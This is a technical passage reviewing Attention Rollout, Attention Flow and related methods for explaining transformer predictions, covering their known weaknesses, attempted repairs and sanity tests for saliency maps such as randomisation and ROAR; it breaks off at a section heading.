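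Abnar and Zuidema tested only encoders. They warned that decoders would favour early tokens and advised normalising for how many positions each token can see, but gave no formula. In *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022) propose a correction for Attention Flow, the related method described below. They divide each score by a factor that depends on position, so that every token would get the same score if all attention weights were equal. They describe the bias as favouring later tokens, but in their network with equal weights the earliest token has the most outgoing connections and so gets the largest flow, which agrees with Abnar and Zuidema.

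The same rule would divide each rollout score by its value under even attention. In the three-token example, this would multiply the first token's score by 1.06 and the last token's score, including any error in it, by about 130.

In *ATMAN*, Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues (2023) adapted rollout to generated text by appending the target answer to the prompt and combining the attention only from the answer's positions. For images, the maps had large artefacts at the last two image patches. The researchers suspect that the causal mask produces these artefacts. Correcting for a bias towards early tokens would not remove them, because these patches are not at the start of the sequence.

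They scored the maps by the share of total relevance that fell on the labelled object. Rollout averaged 43.6%, compared with 65.5% for their own method, which suppresses attention to each token and measures the effect on the answer. The labelled objects covered 56% of the image on average, so Rollout did worse than a uniform map, which carries no information and would have scored about 56%. The score measures plausibility, not faithfulness, but relevance that repeatedly concentrates on the last patches of an image is unlikely to reflect what the model used.

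### Attention Flow

Abnar and Zuidema also proposed Attention Flow, which starts from the same mixed matrices. It treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe and computes the maximum flow between CLS in the top layer and a given input token. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so Attention Flow uses the minimum weight along a path, whereas rollout multiplies the weights. Paths that share a pipe must also share its capacity.

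In the two-layer example, no two paths to the same token share an edge, so the flow to each token is the sum of its three path minimums. This is 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.45 for $a$ and 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.3 = 0.45 for $b$. Attention Flow therefore scores the two tokens equally, while rollout scores $b$ slightly higher. This fits Abnar and Zuidema's examples, where Attention Flow spread relevance over a set of important tokens and rollout drew sharper distinctions.

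The scores need a separate calculation for each token. Calculating the flow to all the inputs at once might save time, but the amount each receives would not be unique. In the example, the total flow is 1, and $a$'s part of it can be anything from 0 to 0.45 without changing the total. In *Generalized Attention Flow*, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025) found that two equivalent ways of setting up the joint problem gave different token scores for every sentence they tried. They add a penalty term that singles out one solution. The original method avoids the problem because the maximum flow to a single token has only one value.

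Attention Flow takes much more computation than rollout. For $d$ layers and $n$ tokens, Abnar and Zuidema give a number of steps that grows as $d n^2$ for rollout and $d^2 n^4$ for Attention Flow. With 12 layers and 197 tokens, that is about 470,000 steps against 217 billion, ignoring constant factors. The rollout figure applies to a single row, which can be computed by starting with the CLS row of the last layer and multiplying it by one matrix at a time. Computing the full matrix $R$ with ordinary matrix multiplication takes on the order of $d n^3$ steps, or about 90 million here.

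On a ten-word sentence, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht measured 0.12 seconds for raw attention, 0.15 seconds for rollout and 2.3 seconds for their version of Attention Flow. Newer algorithms solve flow problems in time almost proportional to the number of edges in the flow network, but Azarkhalili and Libbrecht still consider the running time significant for long texts. Deiseroth and colleagues left Attention Flow out of their comparison because it was too slow for large language models. Metzger and colleagues suggest shrinking the flow network by skipping or averaging layers, or by merging tokens such as "predict" and "ed", which saves time but loses detail.

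### The original experiments

Abnar and Zuidema's main test used an encoder with 6 layers and 8 heads per layer, which predicted verb number with 96% accuracy. On 2,000 test sentences, they compared the maps with two other measures of importance, blank-out and the input gradient. Blank-out replaces one token at a time with an "unknown" token and records how much the probability of the correct answer changes. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

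| CLS row used | Correlation with blank-out | Correlation with gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, first layer | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Raw attention, last layer | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Rollout, last layer | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Attention Flow, last layer | 0.70 | 0.61 |

Rollout clearly improves on the last layer's raw attention. The correlations vary a lot between sentences (standard deviations of 0.22 to 0.39), but with 2,000 sentences the averages are precise to about 0.01. Attention Flow outperforms rollout only in the comparison with gradients.

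The first row of the table shows that raw attention in the first layer, where the tokens have not yet mixed, agrees with both measures almost exactly as well as rollout does. This makes rollout's result less impressive, because the first layer alone could have provided a map of this small model without the multiplication. The problem rollout addresses is still real, since the paper reports correlations between −0.11 and 0.00 for raw attention in the middle layers, 3 and 4.

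The comparison also seems to include the CLS token's own score, so some of the differences in the table may reflect where CLS ranks among the words. At the first layer, rollout differs from raw attention only in the residual step, which halves every weight in the CLS row and then adds 0.5 to CLS itself. This step cannot change the order of the words, yet the correlation with blank-out falls from 0.69 for raw attention to 0.32 for rollout.

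Results on individual sentences were mixed. For "the article on NNP large systems", where NNP stands for a proper noun, the model correctly predicted a singular verb. Rollout gave high scores both to the subject, "article", and to the misleading plural, "systems". These scores may accurately reflect what reached CLS, but a reader can't tell from them which word determined the answer.

The advantage nearly vanished on a larger model. For DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews, the last-layer correlations with gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for Attention Flow. These are averages over only 100 sentences, with standard errors of about 0.02, so the differences are barely distinguishable from chance. More importantly, all three rankings were almost unrelated to the gradient's. Similarly, Biccari and colleagues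 found that in transformers that predict a person's age from blood measurements, rollout and a gradient-based method agreed on some of the top variables, but their complete rankings were only weakly correlated.

Agreement with gradients shows that a map is connected to something the output responds to, which was in doubt for raw attention. But the test cannot show that rollout is right where the gradient is wrong, because a map that correctly ranks an important word highly scores lower if saturation hides that word from the gradient. It also cannot show that rollout is better than a gradient map, because the gradient would agree perfectly with itself. The result may also depend on how each token's gradient is reduced to a single number. The paper does not specify the method, and this choice greatly changed the rankings in the shortcut tests by Bastings and colleagues.

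Low agreement is just as hard to interpret. Rollout estimates routing and the gradient measures sensitivity, so a correlation of 0.13 could mean that rollout failed on DistilBERT or that the two quantities differ in that model. Blank-out is the better check because it measures how the model's output changes when a word is removed. But it removes only one word at a time, so saturation can distort its results too. Both of Abnar and Zuidema's tasks also had only two possible answers. A word that raises the probability of one answer lowers the other's by the same amount, so neither test could lower rollout's score for giving the same map whichever class is being explained.

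## What Attention Rollout leaves out

### One map for every class

A transformer with a CLS token usually computes each class score as $S_c = w_c \cdot z$, where $z$ is the final CLS vector and $w_c$ holds the learned weights for class $c$. Attention Rollout uses only the attention matrices, which the model computes before it applies the class weights. A photograph of a cat and a dog therefore gets the same map whether the user asks about "cat" or "dog". Reversing the sign of every class weight would give the highest-scoring class the lowest score, but the map would stay the same.

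In *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) point out this limitation and add that rollout can't separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. Suppose a patch showing the dog raises the "dog" score by 3, a patch showing the cat lowers it by 2, and CLS draws equally on both. Rollout gives the two patches equal relevance.

Gradient maps depend on the class by definition, but Chefer and colleagues observe that plain gradient and SmoothGrad maps look much the same in practice whichever class they explain. Even so, the similarity between two classes' gradient maps tells us something about how the model scores those classes. Comparing rollout maps can't tell us this, because rollout always produces the same map for every class on a given input.

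### Value vectors and attention sinks

An attention head adds a weighted sum of value vectors to each token, but rollout keeps only the weights. This omission matters most for attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of the attention whatever they contain. In language models the sink is usually the first token. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, measured this in a 12-layer language model on 300 short samples of prose, mathematics and code. From the fourth layer to the eleventh, tokens in the second half of a text gave the first position 56% of their attention on average. This attention depended on the first token's position rather than its content, since blanking out its embedding left the figure at 56%, but giving it the position code of the second token cut the figure to 2%.

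*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (Fu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) explains what the attention sink is for. Softmax forces a head's weights to sum to one, so when few tokens are relevant to a head, the spare weight goes to the first token, whose value vector is close to zero. Setting that vector to exactly zero barely affected performance.

Suppose a head gives 0.9 of its attention to the sink, 0.08 to "key" and 0.02 to "to". If the sink's value vector is zero and the two words' value vectors have equal length, "key" supplies 80% of what the head adds and the sink supplies nothing, even though the sink's entry in the attention matrix is 0.9.

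In a causal decoder, where a path that reaches the first token stays there, users can partly correct for this by dropping that token's score. The ratios between the other tokens' scores don't change. In an encoder, however, the sink attends to other tokens and passes the weight on to them. Take a two-layer encoder in which CLS gives 0.8 of its last-layer attention to a sink, 0.05 to patch $a$ and 0.15 to patch $b$. In the first layer, the sink gives 0.6 of its attention to $a$ and 0.4 to itself, and the other tokens attend only to themselves. With the usual half-and-half mixing, the rollout scores are

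$$a:\ 0.4 \times 0.3 + 0.025 = 0.145, \qquad b:\ 0.075.$$

If the sink's value vector in the last layer is zero, nothing from $a$ reached CLS through the sink. If the value vectors of $a$ and $b$ also have equal length, $b$ contributed three times as much as $a$, but rollout ranks $a$ first. Ran-Milo and colleagues note reports of similar sinks in vision transformers, but this error would arise there only if those sinks also have value vectors near zero.

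### Heads, MLPs and normalisation

Rollout averages all heads equally, including those whose output the model barely uses. Attention sinks are one reason heads contribute unequally. Fu and colleagues show that when the sink's value vector is zero, a head's output is what it would be without the sink, multiplied by one minus the sink's weight. A head that gives the sink a weight of 0.9 therefore produces a tenth of the output it would produce without the sink. They also cite experiments in which removing more than a quarter of the heads left accuracy intact.

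Attention Rollout leaves out the MLP sublayers, which hides how they transform information along a path but doesn't change which positions the path connects. After attention has combined "not" and "good" in one vector, an MLP can turn the pair into evidence for a negative review, but Rollout can show at most that information from both words reached that position. An MLP can also amplify one part of a vector and cancel another.

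Normalisation rescales each token's vector to a standard size, so the effect of a contribution depends on what else the vector contains. An update of length 1 can substantially change a vector of length 2 but hardly alters one of length 50, even though the attention weight may be the same in both cases.

Rollout represents skip connections (also called residual connections) with the identity matrix in each factor, so *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) is incorrect to say that rollout also ignores them. The weakness is that rollout gives them a fixed share of one half, which fitted the language models of Herasimchyk and colleagues much worse than a measured share did.

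### Contraction with depth

The effect of the fixed share grows with every layer. If attention is uniform, each layer keeps half of a token's remaining identity component and spreads the other half evenly over all tokens. After 12 layers, 1/4096 of the identity component is left. With 197 tokens, a token's rollout score is then 0.0053 for itself and 0.0051 for every other token.

The Dobrushin coefficient measures how much the rows of such a matrix differ. For a matrix $P$ whose rows sum to one, it is

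$$\kappa(P) = \frac{1}{2} \max_{i,k} \sum_j |P_{ij} - P_{kj}|.$$

Half the sum of the absolute differences between two rows is the share of the weight that would have to move to turn one row into the other. For the rows (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.05, 0.9, 0.05), this share is 0.6. The coefficient is the share for the two most different rows, so it is 0 when all rows are identical and 1 when two rows have no overlap. For 12 layers of uniform attention, the coefficient is 1/4096.

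The coefficient of a product of matrices is at most the product of their coefficients, and averaging an attention matrix $A$ with the identity gives a matrix whose coefficient is at most $\frac{1}{2}(1 + \kappa(A))$. If every layer's attention matrix has a coefficient of 0.5, each rollout factor has a coefficient of at most 0.75, and the product over 24 layers has a coefficient of at most about 0.001.

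Biccari and colleagues prove that a small coefficient means every row is close to the average row, with absolute differences that sum to less than $2\kappa$. The average row need not be uniform. If every row of a matrix is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the coefficient is 0, but the first token still gets much more weight than the others. When the coefficient is small, the rows barely depend on the receiving token. The CLS row is nearly the same as the row of any patch, so the map no longer shows what reached CLS in particular.

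They measured this contraction in their age-prediction transformers, using rollout averaged over the test data. The last column gives the value that uniform attention would produce.

| Layers | Measured coefficient | Uniform attention |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.125 |
| 11 | 0.00076 | 0.00049 |
| 20 | 0.0000015 | 0.00000095 |

The measured values are so close to the uniform ones that the repeated halving can account for most of the decline. Prediction accuracy barely changed with depth, even though the coefficient shrank. Training did affect the shared row. Its absolute differences from a uniform row summed to about 0.15 in trained models and 0.02 in untrained ones, out of a maximum of almost 2.

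*An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout* (Rola, 2026) applied the coefficient to DINOv2, a family of image transformers trained without labels. The rollout between image patches, averaged over 512 photographs, had a coefficient of 0.093 in the small model and 0.075 in the medium one, which both have 12 layers, and 0.0022 in DINOv2-L, which has 24. Averaging over photographs lowers the coefficient, but an upper bound on it for single photographs averaged only 0.065 in DINOv2-L.

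DINOv2-L's patch features are distinct enough to support semantic segmentation, which assigns an object type to every pixel, and depth estimation from a single image. If rollout described the model well, all the patches would end up with nearly the same vector. Rola concludes that the parts rollout omits must keep the patches distinct. These are the value vectors, the MLPs, the normalisation and the true residual weights, which DINOv2 learns separately for each entry of the vector. The measurement doesn't show which of them matters most, but it does show that near-identical rollout rows are not evidence that a model has mixed its tokens until they can't be told apart.

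An example from the same paper shows that the exact share given to attention can matter a lot. Two tokens that attend only to each other have the attention rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), with a coefficient of 1. Mixing these rows equally with the identity matrix makes both (0.5, 0.5), so the coefficient falls to 0 and rollout treats the tokens as indistinguishable. With an attention share of 0.4, the rows would be (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). The coefficient would then be 0.2, and later layers could amplify the remaining difference.

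### The dispute over attention as explanation

When rollout appeared, researchers were already arguing about whether attention weights explain predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mainly tested models with a single attention layer on top of a BiLSTM, which reads a text in both directions. They reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

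Attention agreed only weakly with the other two measures. On film reviews, its average rank correlation was 0.37 with gradients and about 0.3 with the effect of removing each word. On newsgroup posts, the correlation with gradients was only about 0.1. With a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation with gradients on film reviews rose to about 0.65. Jain and Wallace suspect that agreement is weak because the BiLSTM mixes information across words, so a weight on the position of "waste" applies to a vector that other words have also shaped.

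They then searched for different weights that would leave the prediction unchanged. For one negative review, they could move the attention from "waste" to "was" with no visible effect on the output. Shuffling that review's weights changed the output by a median of 0.006. They found alternative weights for many texts in every dataset. The main exception was hospital notes of patients with diabetes, where a few telling words seem to determine the prediction.

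Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the correlation results but dispute the search for alternative attention weights. Jain and Wallace edited the weights separately for each text and kept the rest of the network fixed, so they did not show that any trained model would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that finding a second explanation doesn't make the first one false. A film review in this dataset has 179 tokens on average and the model outputs a single number, so many weightings unsurprisingly give the same result.

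To make the test fairer, they trained complete models to copy the original's predictions while attending to different words. This worked, though the attention could not change as much as in the edited examples. They then fed fixed attention weights to a simple network that processes each word separately, and scored it on film reviews using F1, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1. The original model's weights gave 0.905, uniform weights 0.863 and the copying model's weights 0.700. The learned weights therefore contain information about which words matter. On two news datasets, however, a model with uniform attention did almost as well as one with learned attention, so the weights there could explain very little.

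Rollout tries to solve the mixing problem. It uses a transformer's attention matrices, which record part of how the words mix, while a BiLSTM has no simple record of this. Jain and Wallace's correlations are therefore not direct evidence against rollout, although rollout's correlation with gradients on DistilBERT was only 0.13.

Their other objection, that different weights can produce the same output, applies at least as strongly to transformers. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) proves that a head's output doesn't determine its attention weights when the text is long enough. Suppose three tokens have value vectors that are the single numbers 0, 1 and 2. The weights (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0) both give an output of 1, though the middle token gets no attention in the first case and all of the attention in the second. In a vision transformer with 197 tokens and value vectors of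 64 numbers, a row of attention weights can change in at least 132 independent directions without affecting the head's output or the row's sum. Rollout multiplies these weights, so identical head outputs can lead to different maps.

*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) makes an argument similar to Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply. It counts an alternative set of attention weights only if the head could compute it from its queries and keys, which excludes many alternatives. The remaining ambiguity still matters for a relevance map, because a reader can't tell which differences between attention weights affected the output. "Effective attention" addresses this by removing the part of the weights that doesn't affect the output, and Abnar and Zuidema suggested building rollout from it. But the resulting weights may not form a probability distribution,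 in which case their product couldn't be read as a set of proportions. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes "efficient attention", a different projection that avoids this problem.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also recommend comparing models trained from different random starting points, to see how much attention varies from that alone. Biccari and colleagues did this for rollout with three training runs at each depth. The rankings of the input variables correlated at roughly 0.65 to 0.80 between runs, lower than for a gradient-based method. Some of this variation may reflect real differences between the trained models, but a ranking from a single run is a weak basis for conclusions about the data.

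### Rollout as a description of routing

Defenders of rollout can reply that it describes how attention routes information and was never meant as a full attribution. Biccari and colleagues use it this way, as a diagnostic of "attention-mediated propagation", and say explicitly that its scores are neither causal effects nor faithful attributions. Abnar and Zuidema likewise offer it as a tool for visualisation and debugging.

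The defence is sound, but the original paper claimed somewhat more than the defence covers. The paper describes the rollout and flow weights as "better approximations of how input tokens contribute to a predicted output" than raw attention.

Even an accurate record of where a model's attention goes may not show what decides the output. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies a language model that has been told not to use a particular word. At the moment of decision, the forbidden word in the instruction received 1.1% of the attention when the model went on to use it and 1.2% when it didn't. The words "Do not" received 0.6% in both cases. These are raw attention weights, not rollout scores, but they show that a model can give the same words nearly the same attention and still behave differently.

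Rollout also has problems as a description of routing. It gives weight to paths through attention sinks, even though they carry no content, and if the residual share is wrong, so is the estimate of how much of each token stays in place. Biccari and colleagues avoid these problems by defining propagation as whatever the rollout matrix encodes. This makes their statements true by definition, but showing how information moved through the actual model still requires separate evidence.

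### What the repairs restore

The smallest fix is to include the value vectors. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) replaces the attention weight $\alpha$ with the length of the vector that the head adds, $\|\alpha f(x)\|$, where $f(x)$ is the token's vector after the value and output projections. A sink with a large weight but a near-zero vector then scores almost nothing. One could rescale each row of these lengths to sum to one and multiply the layers' matrices as in rollout. But lengths ignore direction, so two large contributions that cancel would both get high scores. The map would also still be the same for every class.

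Gradients can bring in the class. For a head with output $o_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, the derivative of the class score with respect to one attention weight is

$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_{ij}} = v_j \cdot \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial o_i}.$$

The first factor is the value vector, so a sink with a near-zero value vector gets a near-zero derivative. The second factor covers everything between the head and the class score, including the later MLPs and normalisation. The derivative's sign also shows whether more attention to the token would raise or lower the score.

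*GMAR* uses these gradients only to weight the heads. It backpropagates from the highest logit, takes the L1 or L2 norm of each head's gradients, and turns the norms into weights that sum to one. The map can depend on the class, but only weakly, because the norm removes the sign and every token in a head gets the same weight. The method therefore can't separate a cat patch from a dog patch that the same head attends to. The published algorithm also applies one set of head weights to all layers, although the third head in one layer has no particular connection to the third head in another.

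The algorithm treats residual connections differently from rollout too. It multiplies by the weighted attention matrix and then adds $\alpha$ times the identity, which for two layers gives

$$A_1 A_2 + \alpha A_2 + \alpha I.$$

*GMAR* leaves out the paths that use attention in the first layer and the residual connection in the second. Multiplying $(A_1 + \alpha I)$ by $(A_2 + \alpha I)$ would also give a term $\alpha A_1$ for these paths.

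Chefer and colleagues apply the gradient to each attention weight separately. They combine it with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the class score and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn. If two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to a unit with a relevance of 8, they receive 6 and 2. The total should stay the same from layer to layer. For each layer, the method computes

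$$\bar{A} = I + \operatorname{mean}_h \big(\nabla A_h \odot R_h\big)^+,$$

where $\nabla A_h$ contains the gradients of head $h$'s attention weights, $R_h$ contains their relevance, $\odot$ multiplies matching entries and the plus sign replaces negative products with zero. It then multiplies these matrices across the layers, as rollout does, and reads the CLS row.

A follow-up paper, *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2021), extends the approach to models in which one sequence attends to another, such as a caption attending to an image. According to *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023), a survey, it also weights the heads by gradients and keeps only positive values. The effect is easy to see if we multiply the gradients by the attention weights themselves. Suppose CLS gives 0.2 of its attention to a dog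 patch and 0.3 to a cat patch:

| Class explained | Gradients (dog patch, cat patch) | Scores (dog patch, cat patch) |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 4, −3 | 0.8, 0 |
| Cat | −2, 5 | 0, 1.5 |

Plain rollout would start from 0.2 and 0.3 for both classes. The repair makes the map class-specific and gives each weight its own importance, but it has new limitations. It removes evidence against a class from the map because it sets negative products to zero. It also reintroduces saturation, because a locally flat class score has gradients near zero even where attention brought in decisive evidence.

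AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, propagates relevance back to the input instead of multiplying attention matrices. Attention is difficult for LRP because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. If a weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4, the output is 2. Multiplying each factor by its derivative gives 2 for the weight and 2 for the value, so the total relevance is 4, twice the output. Chefer and colleagues correct the total by rescaling, while AttnLRP changes the backward rules. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) describes an efficient version that takes one backward pass with modified derivatives at the non-linear functions, attention layers and normalisation layers, then multiplies the result by the input.

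This approach covers the MLPs too. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), relevance can pass unchanged through an MLP's activation function, but early LRP implementations for transformers omitted the MLP blocks. Methods called "LRP for transformers" can therefore cover different parts of the model.

| Method | Depends on the class | Value vectors | Importance of heads | MLPs and normalisation |
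|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Rollout | No | No | All equal | No |
| Value-weighted norms | No | Length only | Through vector lengths | No |
| *GMAR* | Through head weights | Through head weights | One weight per head | Through head weights |
| Chefer and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Separate for each attention weight | Yes |
| AttnLRP | Yes | Yes | Through relevance | Yes |

The last two methods estimate contribution, which is different from what rollout estimates. Someone who wants to know where attention could have carried information, regardless of class, may still prefer a routing map with better residual shares and value-weighted norms.

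### Models without a standard rollout

Attention Rollout's definition assumes that every layer has an attention matrix over the same tokens, and Abnar and Zuidema take their maps from the CLS row, although they describe their methods as applicable to any architecture with self-attention. Swin uses windowed attention and has no CLS token. It also merges neighbouring patches, so its later attention matrices cover fewer tokens. A user could adapt the method by entering zeros for pairs of patches in different windows, adding a matrix for each merging step and averaging the final rows. The original definition does not specify these choices, and other choices would give different maps.

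Models with linear attention save computation by summing over keys and values without building the full attention matrix. Researchers can often work out the implied weights afterwards, but in some designs these weights can be negative or fail to sum to one, in which case the rollout product no longer describes proportions.

Some recent language models with ordinary softmax attention raise a similar problem. Fu and colleagues describe how GPT-OSS adds a learned number to the denominator of the softmax to absorb spare attention, so the weights on real tokens sum to less than one. If those weights are 0.08 and 0.02, rescaling them to sum to one gives 0.8 and 0.2, which makes a nearly inactive head look fully active. Qwen3-Next multiplies each head's output by a separate gate after the softmax. Its attention rows still sum to one, but they don't show whether the gate was open.

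## Testing whether a map reflects the model

A careful user would start with the test that takes the least work, randomizing the model's weights and checking whether the map changes. They would then remove the parts of the input that the map ranks highest and see how the output changes. Tests that take more work retrain the network on images with those parts removed, or use artificial images where the correct map is obvious.

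### Randomising the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests of whether a map depends on what the model has learned. The first replaces the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the one that computes the class scores down to the input, and computes a new map after each step. The second trains a new network on the same images with their labels shuffled. Their networks memorised the shuffled labels, with over 95% accuracy on the training images, but did no better than chance on new ones. If a map stays the same in either test, it is little evidence of what the original network learned.

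"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" applied the weight test to Inception v3 with ImageNet photographs, randomising the weights in 17 steps, and to small networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but Guided Backpropagation maps did not, even when every weight was random. For a network that estimates a child's age from an X-ray, the Guided Backpropagation maps before and after complete randomisation were virtually indistinguishable. Smilkov and colleagues had found that Guided Backpropagation gave the sharpest maps, so sharpness is a poor reason to trust a map.

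For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the signs of the map values became unrelated to the originals almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the absolute values stayed similar. The outline of a bird remained visible after many randomization steps. Both methods multiply the gradient by the input, so the picture appears in the map whatever the gradient is.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, measured this effect by leaving the multiplication out of Integrated Gradients. Without it, image maps made after randomisation were only about half as similar to the originals. On a BERT sentiment classifier, the similarity fell to about zero with or without the multiplication. They suggest that embeddings have no visible structure to carry over into the map, and that positive and negative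 values cancel when summed into one score per word. A method that fails this test on photographs may therefore not fail it on text.

The outline of an object can also appear in the plain gradient of an untrained network. Adebayo and colleagues show this for a network that applies a single 3 by 3 convolutional filter, followed by ReLUs and a sum. A pixel's gradient depends only on which of the nine ReLUs around it are on. In a uniform region, the same ReLUs are on around every pixel, so the gradient is constant, but at an edge the pattern changes and the gradient changes with it.

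The evidence for SmoothGrad is less clear. Adebayo and colleagues found that its maps changed substantially in the label test. They plotted its results in the weight test but did not say in the text whether it passed. *FedXCrop* (2026) ran the weight test on a crop-disease classifier with 40 apple images. SmoothGrad maps kept a rank correlation of 0.75 with the originals after the final classifier was randomised, and 0.81 after the last feature block was also randomised. The correlation fell to 0.32 only when the randomisation reached earlier layers. Grad-CAM's correlation had already dropped to 0.39 when only the final classifier was randomised. *FedXCrop* concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails the test, because low-level image structure determines much of the map.

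That conclusion may be a little harsh. When only the top layers are random, the lower layers still respond to the same edges and spots, so the new score, though meaningless, still depends on many of the same pixels. A correct sensitivity map of this partly randomized network could therefore look much like the original map. But the result means that a user can't use such a map to tell what the top layers decided.

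*Playing the network backward* (2026) found that some kinds of map for a standard vision transformer kept part of their structure even after complete randomisation. The highest rank correlation with the original maps was 0.454, for a version of layer-wise relevance propagation.

Published weight tests of plain Attention Rollout are hard to find, but its definition partly predicts the outcome. Rollout doesn't use the class weights, so randomising them cannot change the map. Randomising the attention layers usually will, because their weights determine the attention matrices. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tested a version of rollout that uses gradients. After complete randomisation, its maps had a cosine similarity of nearly 1 with the originals, although the ranking of the patches had deteriorated.

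Cosine similarity is misleading for smooth maps without negative values. The maps (1.0, 1.1, 0.9) and (1.1, 0.9, 1.0) have a cosine similarity of 0.99 and a rank correlation of −0.5. Rollout maps of deep models are often this flat, so a randomisation test of rollout should compare ranks.

### What passing and failing mean

Passing the test is a minimum requirement. A method that drew a random number for each pixel, using the network's weights as the seed, would pass easily without explaining the prediction. Noise also makes the test easier to pass, because two noisy maps correlate weakly even when they share some structure. The plain gradient passes, which shows that it depends on the trained weights, but not that its largest values fall on the pixels that determined the prediction.

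When a method fails by producing similar maps for a random network and a trained one, the cause may be the task rather than the method. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that an MNIST image contains only a digit. A random network's map may highlight the digit because the image contains nothing else, and the trained network's map should highlight it too.

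They therefore designed tasks in which the correct map differs from what an untrained network would highlight. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognise which images were incomplete. In another, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation now gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks. In the paired photographs, it highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both pictures for the random one.

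These examples count against the claim that Guided Backpropagation is independent of the model. But for an ordinary photograph of one object, the map could still look the same for a working network and a broken one. The evidence also consists of example maps that Yona and Greenfeld judged by eye. They also conclude that the test may be too weak to choose between methods, which seems right because the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation both pass it on the new tasks.

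### Deletion and insertion

Deletion tests check whether the output depends on the parts a map ranks highest. The user blanks the input a few parts at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, runs the model after each step and plots the probability of the class. Suppose that with 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of a photograph blanked, the probabilities are 0.9, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 for one map's order and 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for another's. The areas under the two curves are 0.25 and 0.55, and the first map does better because its area is smaller. An insertion test starts from a blank image and restores the highest-ranked parts first, so a larger area is better.

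Both tests take little compute because they need only forward passes. But blanking removes evidence and also produces an image unlike anything in the training data. Hooker and colleagues measured how large the second effect can be by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. Networks trained from scratch on images with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed to classify the photographs was still there, but the original network couldn't use it.

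A steep deletion curve may mean that the map identified the important pixels, or that blanking those pixels made the image especially strange. Comparing the map with a random ranking helps but doesn't solve the problem, because a solid block of grey and thousands of scattered grey dots may disrupt a network's output to different degrees.

### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", to separate the two effects:

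1. Make a relevance map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked share of each image's pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the modified training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the modified test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the map.

The new network is trained on images with grey pixels, so these should no longer disrupt its predictions. The team used ResNet-50 on ImageNet and two smaller datasets, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food 101 (dishes). They removed 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the pixels and trained five networks for each condition. For comparison, they also removed pixels at random and with an edge filter that does not depend on the model. The table shows the percentage accuracy after removing 90% of the pixels.

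| Ranking | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 66.7 | 84.5 |
| Random | 38.1 | 68.4 |
| Edge filter | 44.3 | 69.6 |
| Gradient | 56.1 | 78.4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 60.3 | 80.9 |
| SmoothGrad | 65.0 | 83.1 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 12.4 | 8.3 |
| VarGrad | 9.2 | 15.7 |

On ImageNet, accuracy was 66.8% after removal based on the gradient, 63.5% after random removal, 11.1% with SmoothGrad-Squared and 10.4% with VarGrad. Accuracy varied far too little between repeated runs to explain these gaps.

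On Birdsnap, removing the 90% of pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points, so the 10% it ranked lowest must have contained nearly everything a network needs. The likely reason for this odd result is that Hooker and colleagues ranked the pixels by signed value. Suppose two pixels on a bird have derivatives of 5 and −5, and two in the background have 1 and −1. A signed ranking puts the −5 last, so the test keeps one of the two pixels to which the score is most sensitive.

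Most displayed gradient maps use absolute values, which would rank both bird pixels first. Squaring gives the same ranking. When Hooker and colleagues squared the three kinds of single map they tested, all three did slightly better than random. The common summary that gradients are no better than chance therefore applies to signed gradients, not to the usual unsigned maps. Hooker and colleagues don't report results for SmoothGrad with absolute values taken after averaging, which is how many people display it.

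### Why squaring might matter

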